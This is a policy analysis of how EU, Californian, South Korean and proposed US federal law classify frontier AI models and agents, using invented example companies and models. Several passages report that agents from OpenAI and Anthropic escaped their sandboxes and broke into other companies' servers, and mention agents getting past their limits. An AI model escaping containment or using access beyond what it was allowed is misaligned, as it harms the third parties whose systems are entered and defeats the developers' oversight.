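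General laws can cover conduct that legislators did not foresee when they wrote an AI statute, but they give developers little guidance beforehand. A company can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 operations, but it may not learn whether its sandbox was secure enough until a court rules. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on frontier developers but would preserve generally applicable laws. A suit like this one could therefore probably go ahead even if Congress displaced SB 53's reporting rules.

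### Models that were still in testing

SB 53 covers a developer's storage and internal use of a frontier model, whether or not the model has customers. Coverage under the EU's AI Act may depend heavily on whether the model is released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

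One argument for leaving such models out is that the AI Act is a law about products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is built around concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Freshfields explains that under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, "making available" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that keeps a model in a sandbox has not supplied it to anyone.

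Two exclusions in Article 2 support this reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats both as possible objections to covering models used inside a company, and also gives four arguments for coverage based on Article 2(1).

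The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports the same view. The Act's notification rule supports this view, because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts. Lawmakers would have had little reason to require this if they thought the Commission had no role before a model's release. A defender of the product reading could reply that early notice only prepares the Commission for the release.

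Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* explains that models used only internally are generally out of scope unless they are essential for providing a product or service to others, or their use affects people's rights. A research model that helps to build a company's commercial models might meet the first condition. The second might apply if agents obtain personal data about people in the EU, although the Commission's guidelines refer to "internal processes", a term that does not fit an unplanned break-in well.

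The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside. The exclusion therefore does not clearly apply here, even though an agent on another company's servers has plainly reached the real world. It would fit better if a developer deliberately connected an unreleased agent to the internet to see how it performed.

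The Commission's life-cycle argument is most convincing for a model that its developer later releases in the EU, because the testing was part of preparing a product for that market. It is also convincing for an experimental version of a model already on sale, which the Commission would treat as the same model. It is weakest for a model that a developer trains, tests and retires without offering it to anyone. A life-cycle rule determines how long the duties last for a model the Act covers, not whether the Act covers it. To apply the Act to a model with no connection to the market, the Commission would need one of the exceptions for internal use.

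OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not settle the matter, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to. Nor do the Commission's information requests, which also concern models that the companies already sell. The EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide, after a provider contested a fine or an order.

Even if the Commission is right about the duties, some of its powers work poorly for unreleased models. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but this has no effect on a model that isn't on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as restrictions on internet access until a provider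 has fixed the problem. Such safeguards would be more useful than a recall because they would also apply to the next experiment.

Victims of a test may also have trouble getting compensation. Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. A court would then have to decide whether to accept that argument from a developer that did little to prevent the escape. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. Jahangir reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, now say the incidents have exposed gaps in the law.

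## One agent classified under several laws, and proposals that combine the tests

A company that sells AI in several countries has to check each product against several of these tests. The invented company with models L and S will check its products against the laws of the EU, California and South Korea, and against the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress. South Korea's AI Basic Act has both a capability tier and an action tier, each with its own duties.

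### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025. The act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records that the president signed the decree on 21 January, the day before it took effect. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for the most advanced models, and broader governance duties for high-impact systems.

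High-impact AI is the action tier. In the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system belongs to it if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and its use falls in one of these areas:

- energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport;
- health care and medical devices;
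- biometric information in criminal investigations or arrests;
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as employment and loan assessments;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service;
- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

The government can add areas by decree. Because the definition has two parts, a program that books meeting rooms at a power station is probably not high-impact, even though power stations fall within a listed area.

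An operator of high-impact AI must have a plan for protecting users, provide for human intervention and supervision, and document its safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It must also "make efforts" to assess the AI's effects on fundamental rights before putting it into a product, a weaker duty than having to complete an assessment.

Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies that develop AI or use it in their business, when they provide high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026). Companies check for themselves whether they are covered or ask a government body to confirm it. IAPP notes that the Act offers little detail on which company in the supply chain owes which duty. The seller of a hiring tool clearly provides high-impact AI. It is less certain that the Act covers an employer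 that uses the tool on its own applicants, because the employer may not be providing AI to anyone.

High-performance AI is the tier defined by capability. The South Korean government's draft decree of November 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry in charge then said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. According to the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, the ministry had considered both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, and may adjust the figure later.

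Compute alone may not put a system in this tier. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that adds risk-based criteria to the threshold. Companies in the tier have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and submit the results. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

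The duties are already in force, but Yoo (2026) reports that the government has promised a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, so it will last until at least 22 January 2027. Even then, only companies that ignore an order to correct a violation can be fined, and the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,300), according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. California, by comparison, can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

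Before the law took effect, the technology think tank ITIF criticised both tiers in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It argued that the broad definitions cover ordinary tools, that compute thresholds are blunt, and that the law requires too much paperwork instead of overseeing performance. The first criticism is partly right, because "judgements or evaluations" could describe much office software. However, the requirement of a significant impact should exclude much of that software if officials apply it strictly.

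### Six products under four laws

Suppose the company sells its writing assistant, hiring tool and office agent in all of these places, each in an L version and an S version, and advertises the agent for general office work. The table treats the FRONTIER Act as if Congress had passed it, but in July Representative Obernolte had only introduced the bill and the U.S. House of Representatives had referred it to committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill cleared by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

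The California column combines SB 53, which covers developers, with the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which cover businesses that use the products. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems of this kind start in December 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California | FRONTIER Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | Systemic risk presumed: above 10^25 | Outside SB 53: below 10^26 | Outside: below 10^26 | Not high-performance: below 10^26 |
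| Model S | Basic duties only: between 10^23 and 10^25 | Outside SB 53: below 10^26 | Outside: below 10^26 | Not high-performance: below 10^26 |
| Writing assistant, L or S | High-risk if the provider does not clearly exclude listed uses | User covered if the assistant makes significant decisions without human involvement | Outside: product type is irrelevant | Transparency duties: generative AI |
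| Hiring tool, L or S | High-risk: listed purpose | Employer covered if no human is sufficiently involved | Outside: product type is irrelevant | High-impact: employment assessment |
| Office agent, L or S | Same test as the assistant | Same test as the assistant | Outside: product type is irrelevant | Transparency duties; high-impact only if used in a listed area |

The agent's administrator credentials and payment account don't affect any of its results. The agent could do far more damage to a customer's business than the writing assistant could, but the two products get the same result in every column unless a customer uses the agent for a more sensitive purpose.

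### A larger model from a richer company

Another company earned $1 billion last year and trained model M with 2×10^26 operations. It sells M in the same three forms.

| Law | Status of M or its developer | Reason | Effect on the three products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Above 10^25 | None: purpose decides, as before |
| California | Large frontier developer | Above 10^26, with revenue over $500 million | SB 53 covers M in all three; the rules on decisions are unchanged |
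| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer if AI spending reached $1 billion over 36 months; otherwise frontier developer | Above 10^26, with revenue over $50 million | The same duties for M in all three |
| South Korea | High-performance, if M also meets the risk criteria | At least 10^26 | Safety duties for all three; the hiring tool is high-impact as well |

M took five times as much compute as L, but the EU puts both in the same tier. In California, L's developer has no duties under SB 53, while M's developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If M's developer had earned only $300 million, it would have had to report incidents and publish basic facts about M, but would not have needed the framework.

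Under the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion in annual revenue is well above the minimum for a large developer, so the company's spending determines its tier. The company would not be a very large developer even if it earned $1 billion in each of the past three years, because that tier requires more than $5 billion.

### Equal models and equal permissions, treated differently

L and S score alike, but in the EU the company automatically has the duties for systemic risk, including protection against theft, only for L. Those duties apply to S only if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a thief would gain as much from stealing S as from stealing L.

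The American threshold can produce the same result. M's developer could distil M into a smaller model, D, which scores as well as M but took only 5×10^25 operations to train, and use D in the products it sells. The developer would still be a frontier developer because it trained M, but D would not be a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, so the developer could leave D out of the framework.

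Some lawmakers have tried to prevent this by looking at where a model came from. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a covered model, and a bill in Arizona used the same criteria, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The FRONTIER Act does something similar, but only in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce restricted M because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order would normally also apply to any model the developer later trained in substantial part on M's outputs, regardless of its compute.

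SB 53 can also treat agents with the same permissions differently. Suppose two customers give their agents the same administrator credentials and a $10,000 spending limit, but one agent runs on S and the other on M. Only M's developer has duties under SB 53, although the customer's loss is the same if either agent deletes the wrong database. This makes sense for a law about catastrophes, since M may be much better at attacking computers or helping to make weapons, but it leaves little protection against ordinary accidents with agents.

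In South Korea, the agent's classification can also depend on the customer's business. An electricity supplier that lets the office agent adjust its network may be using high-impact AI, but a furniture shop that gives the agent equally broad access to its own computers probably isn't. A stricter rule for the supplier is reasonable because a mistake there could cut off power to thousands of people, though a mistake at the shop could still lose the business all its money.

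### Two ways to combine tests

A law can cover only models that meet both tests, or any model that meets either one. The choice affects which mistakes are more common.

Suppose a compute threshold identifies 80 of every 100 dangerous models, and an evaluation identifies 90 per cent of the dangerous models it is applied to. If a model must meet both tests, the law covers 72 of the 100. Twenty fall below the threshold and are never evaluated, and the evaluation misses another eight. If regulators evaluate every model and either test is enough, the law covers 98, provided that the tests' mistakes are independent.

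The drawback of accepting either test is that the law covers more harmless models. If each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models and the tests err independently, a law that requires both will cover 1 per cent of those models, while a law that accepts either will cover 19 per cent. These rates are invented, and real tests often make the same mistakes, but the trade-off is general. A model can enter the EU's top tier through either high-impact capabilities or designation. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending for its higher tiers, so it is more likely to err by covering too little.

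The table compares three proposals for combining tests.

| Proposal | Information needed | Who holds it | When it becomes available | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then evaluation | Training compute; results of capability tests | The developer; outside evaluators with access to the model | Compute estimates before training; test results once a model exists | Dangerous models below the filter; abilities that the tests do not bring out |
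| Several thresholds, any one of them sufficient | General benchmark scores; tests for particular dangers; possibly compute or spending | The developer; public and specialist testers | Company figures early; scores after training | More harmless models covered; dangers for which no test exists |
| Separate duties for developers and for those who grant permissions | Test results for the model; the agent's tools, credentials, limits and approval steps | The developer; whoever sets up the agent | Test results before release; permissions at set-up and after each change | Poor choices by customers; agents that get past their limits; private use that regulators cannot see |

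### Compute first, then an evaluation

The first proposal, from Heim and Koessler, uses compute only to select which models to evaluate. Ansari finds that researchers broadly agree that thresholds need a supplement of this kind. Even Erben and colleagues, whose paper Ansari considers the most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold, treat compute used after training as an open problem.

With a filter at 10^25, an evaluator would examine L but not S. If the evaluator found nothing alarming in L, its developer could be excused from the heavier duties. If L turned out to be dangerous, the company would have good reason to suspect S too, because it knows that the two models score alike. A law could therefore require developers to report any smaller model that matches one of their evaluated models on the relevant tests. This would cover S but not a similar model from a company that had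 never trained a large one.

Lowering the compute filter would also catch more small models, but regulators would have many more models to evaluate. By Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025, moving the filter from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would have meant about ten times as many.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, leaving their models more prone to errors and bias. Developers would have less reason to stop early if crossing the threshold led only to an evaluation, but they would still have some, because an evaluation takes time and might find a problem.

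### Several thresholds at once

Brundage and colleagues discuss the second proposal in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* about which companies should undergo audits. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Their definition resembles one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but includes systems as well as models, so an audit could consider the tools that turn a model into an agent.

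This definition would treat L and S alike because it depends on how well they perform. However, the number of models it covers would change with the pace of progress, a problem Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If the best score on a benchmark was 60 a year ago and is 62 today, only models scoring at least 60 are within a year of the state of the art. If the best score a year ago was 30, every model scoring at least 30 is covered. A developer might also move in or out of coverage because of what its competitors released, without changing its own model.

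A test of general ability can also miss specialised models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a model could be covered if it met any one of several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular kinds of risk. A model that scored poorly on general benchmarks but was very good at designing pathogens would then be covered, as long as there was a test for that ability.

Watson, whom Ansari cites, would instead combine different sources of capability in a weighted framework. If the framework produced a single total, a low score for general ability might offset a high score for biology. Separate thresholds are therefore safer when one dangerous ability alone can cause a disaster.

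Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to tests with many qualitative parts because the uncertainty would discourage innovation. Separate numerical thresholds largely meet this objection, since a developer can check each one. The developer would still have to pay for more tests, and a small company might decide not to release a product.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, so that fewer harmless models are covered. A regulator could exempt a large translation model in days, for example. This would work only if the regulator had enough skilled staff. Companies would have a strong incentive to present their models as harmless, and a broad requirement could encourage auditors to produce many poor audits quickly.

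### Separate duties for developers and for those who grant permissions

In the third proposal, the developer is responsible for the model, and whoever connects it to tools and accounts is responsible for its permissions. Suppose the furniture shop's agent deletes the shop's accounting records. The developer would have had to test how reliably the agent follows instructions and tell customers the results. The shop would have had to restrict the agent's credentials or require approval for deletions. Neither could have done the other's job well, because the developer did not know what was on the shop's server and the shop could not test the model thoroughly.

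Ansari separates four roles: the developer, the deployer or integrator, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. One company can have several of these roles, as the invented company does when it trains L and also sells an agent built on it. A law would therefore have to base a company's duties on what it does rather than label it as one type. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would start by placing duties on the original developers of models and giving voluntary guidance to companies that adapt those models, before regulating the adapting companies directly.

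American law could divide the duties between the federal government and the states. The U.S. House bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, as long as they did not also impose duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A state could probably require a business to approve an agent's large payments, but would have more trouble requiring the developer to test the model for the same purpose.

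The bill takes some account of what a model is connected to. If M's developer added a feature that let M control a computer, and this required a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to publish another report. A customer that gave M administrator credentials would not have to report anything. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could limit an order to particular uses or means of access, for example by barring M from running unsupervised on outside networks.

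Splitting the duties requires someone to check the deployers, who far outnumber developers. Cloud companies could help, since many models run on their computers. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, propose that these companies verify the identity of customers who rent computing power for advanced AI development. Extending such checks to everyday use would be harder, because a customer may send huge numbers of small, automated requests. Inspecting the requests would also intrude more on privacy than recording who trained a model, because it would reveal what people use AI for.

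Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI while it runs, and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself. Controls outside the model, such as restricted credentials, can still work after fine-tuning removes the built-in ones. They are of little use if the person who removed the safeguards also issues the credentials, which is usually the case when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

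## How the EU and the United States can change their definitions, and why neither has settled them

The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. The European Commission can change it without a new law but has not done so. The United States has no binding federal threshold. Several states have their own, but President Trump wants to override state AI laws. Members of Congress have drafted federal definitions that differ from one another.

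### The Commission's power to amend the threshold

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts to amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to change the compute threshold and add benchmarks. The Commission is supposed to act when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art, and it may raise or lower them.

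Under Article 97, which the European Parliament and Council restated in July 2026, the Commission adopts the act and notifies both institutions. Either can block it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. A threshold adopted in December 2026 would therefore normally take effect between March and June 2027, or earlier if both institutions promised not to object. France and Germany could not block it alone, because the Council needs a qualified majority of governments to object.

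The Commission holds this power until August 2029. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, and either can revoke it at any time.

The Commission can use the same procedure to change much of the Act's action tier. It can amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the exceptions for minor tasks, but it can add uses only within the eight areas already listed, such as employment. A tier for office agents with administrator credentials would need a new law from Parliament and the Council, because an agent's permissions are not one of those areas.

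### Two ways to update 10^25

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. The Act already lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, so a new mechanism would help most if it specified what evidence is enough.

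Nearly everyone in this dispute calls the threshold outdated. Two trends have made it so, but growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, while gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it.

Epoch AI's estimates of yearly growth in compute (fivefold) and in efficiency (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold) show how far apart the two corrections are after three years:

| What the update keeps constant | Calculation | New threshold |
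|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest training runs | 10^25 × 5³ | 1.25×10^27 FLOP |
| Level of ability, with slow progress in efficiency | 10^25 ÷ 1.8³ | 1.7×10^24 FLOP |
| Level of ability, with fast progress in efficiency | 10^25 ÷ 5.3³ | 6.7×10^22 FLOP |

The first threshold would exclude L, S and even M, the model trained with 2×10^26 operations, while the second would include all three. The third is below the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, so it would cover hundreds of models and be useless as a filter. These are rough extrapolations, but no plausible change in the growth rates would make the two corrections agree.

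The Act's wording supports raising the threshold, because its standard is relative to the most advanced models. The safety argument for raising it is weaker, since a dangerous ability stays dangerous after better models appear. A higher threshold could therefore exclude models that are still dangerous, and a rebuttal procedure could not bring them back because it only lets models out of the tier.

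### The Commission's delay

The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update on 18 September 2025 at the AI Board, where their representatives meet. Bertuzzi reported that it preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. This helps explain why the simplification law that followed did not change the threshold.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The top priority was the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had low priority, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026. This order suits developers that want a higher threshold better than it suits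 anyone worried about S, whose compute alone would not put it in the top tier.

By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable. Predictability matters to developers because they plan large training runs months ahead. In early December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

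Staffing is another reason the threshold matters. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August. Epoch's list from mid-2025 already had 33 models above 10^25, about one per staff member. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have left only a few of those models, but the Commission could also hire more people or examine the riskiest models first. The July law requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, but sets no figure.

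In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute. A more accurate threshold would do little good if a provider could understate its compute without anyone noticing.

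### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed several other parts of the AI Act, but it did not change how the Act classifies general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Classification and duties of general-purpose models (Articles 51–55) | None |
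| List of high-risk uses in Annex III | None; later start date |
| Products covered by EU safety laws | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery moves to its own sector's rules |
| Prohibited practices | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| Supervision | AI Office alone supervises some systems built on general-purpose models |
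| Agents | A code for bodies that assess AI products; no new duty |

The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and combine purpose with capability. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system without reasonable safeguards if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban just by advertising it for other uses. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the prohibited purpose.

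This definition is more careful than a compute threshold or a list of uses because it covers both what the system can do and what the provider has done to prevent it. It works partly because the harm is specific, so an evaluator can try to produce the forbidden images and see whether the safeguards hold. A similar rule for an office agent would be harder to write, since deleting a file may be harmless or disastrous depending on the file.

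Under the change in supervision, the AI Office has exclusive authority over many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it would supervise the invented company's hiring tool. A national authority would supervise an identical tool that a competitor built on a model bought from an unrelated company. Both companies would have the same duties, but the competitor's regulator might have less experience of AI models.

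The Omnibus also affects the employer that turns a writing assistant into a hiring tool and so becomes its provider. The original provider, which knows the most about the assistant, must normally help the employer comply by sharing documentation, known limitations and technical access. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

"Agentic AI" appears once in the new annexes, in an entry covering "other emerging AI technologies". The entry is part of a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. It does not define an agent, and falling under it does not make an agent high-risk.

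Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave the EU more time. This criticism of the changes is fair for hiring tools, whose providers have sixteen more months to meet much the same requirements. It is less fair for machinery, which now follows separate rules, or for image generators.

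### Why the Commission does not want new rules for agents

The Commission's case starts with how broad the existing definitions are. In April 2026, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems and also through the transparency rules for generative AI (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). Those transparency rules began to apply on 2 August. Chatbots and other interactive systems must now tell users that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

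On 9 October, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Virkkunen said again that existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)). The argument is strongest when applied to developers of the most advanced models, because a separate definition of "agent" would add little to the Commission's existing powers over them.

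Many governments are also reluctant to add rules so soon after the last set, according to Digital Watch's *AI agents test limits of EU rules*. A new legal category would bring new disputes about what it covers, such as whether a chatbot that can search the web is an agent.

The Commission can still change course. It writes that the AI Office is monitoring agents, will consider strategies for their risks "if need be", and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has questioned Virkkunen about agents, and the reply raised doubts about whether every agent counts as an AI system under the Act (MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In November, an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups was considering whether to work on agents.

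None of this applies to the ordinary office agent built on S, because no EU official has to ask what its credentials allow it to delete. The Commission's position is defensible if existing data protection, cyber security and liability laws handle such accidents well enough. Regulators could test that by collecting cases where ordinary agents caused losses, as well as the spectacular ones from large laboratories.

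### State laws and the attempt to displace them

In the United States, the definitions that bind developers today are in state statutes. California, New York and Illinois set their compute and revenue thresholds in the laws themselves, so changing either number normally takes another vote of the legislature. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it cannot make the changes itself.

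President Trump tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order also tried to make some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws, and it called for a national framework to be proposed to Congress. It did not set a federal test for which models or systems the law should cover.

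The Justice Department later intervened in xAI's suit over Colorado's law on automated decisions. In such a case, a court can remove a state's definition but cannot supply another. If a court blocked Colorado's law, for example, an employer in Denver could use a hiring tool without giving the notices the law requires, and no federal AI statute would replace the law.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, therefore depends mainly on Congress. Its members spent the second half of 2026 disagreeing about how much state law to displace and what to replace it with.

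### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its heavier duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would have left state laws on the use of AI in place.

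"Development" covers much more than catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013 among the laws that would be preempted. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The document described the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption.

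Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its preemption is narrower, covering only developers' duties on catastrophic risk, so a state law on training data is more likely to survive. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the three state safety laws as the ones to be preempted, but those laws already exist and the ban is on "new" obligations. Clearer wording in the bill could prevent a lawsuit over whether they survive.

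The sponsors also replaced the revenue test with one that combines revenue and spending on AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that tying coverage to large investments would spare start-ups and smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The two versions came seven weeks apart and would have given the heavier duties to different companies. For example, the June version would have given them to the invented retail group, and the July version to the AI start-up.

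### A threshold that can only rise

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let an official update its definitions. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could use regulations to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusions. Any increase would take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication.

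The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, which can be a reason to lower a compute threshold. Suppose government tests showed that D, which its developer distilled from M using 5×10^25 operations, was as good as M at helping people make weapons. That evidence would support a threshold below 5×10^25, but the Under Secretary could only leave it at 10^26 or raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

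The restriction exists so that a small company can start a training run below the threshold knowing that no official will later bring the model under the law. But it also means that officials can correct a threshold that covers too many models, but not one that covers too few. The EU's delegated-act power has no such limit, although the Commission would probably face strong resistance from France and Germany if it tried to lower the 10^25 threshold.

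### The Senate draft and the midterm elections

Senate negotiators were working on a different approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. The draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws.

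The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", which Reuters took to mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The negotiators had not published a text, so a developer could not tell whether a model like M would be covered. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. This disagreement matters for the definition because whoever runs the tests would in practice decide which models count as unsafe.

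| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties apply to | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above both a revenue and a spending threshold | Developers of models with the most advanced capabilities |
| State laws displaced | Laws targeting model development, for three years | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | State AI laws; details unpublished |
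| Power to stop a model | None in the summary | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block release |

More proposals followed in November, one from Trahan and another from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy. By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

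Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Two of the three senators who led the September talks, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, are Republicans and will lose those positions. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

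The election probably makes broad preemption less likely, since Democrats govern the three states whose safety laws preemption could override. It does not settle what a federal law should cover. Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the preemption clauses that Carson, a former Democratic member of Congress, called a "generational mistake".

### Who can change what

| | EU AI Act | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act | June 2026 executive order |
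|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Law in force | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's from January 2027 | Bill | Voluntary for developers |
| Threshold for models | 10^25 FLOP, or a finding on capability or impact | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Classified test of cyber capability |
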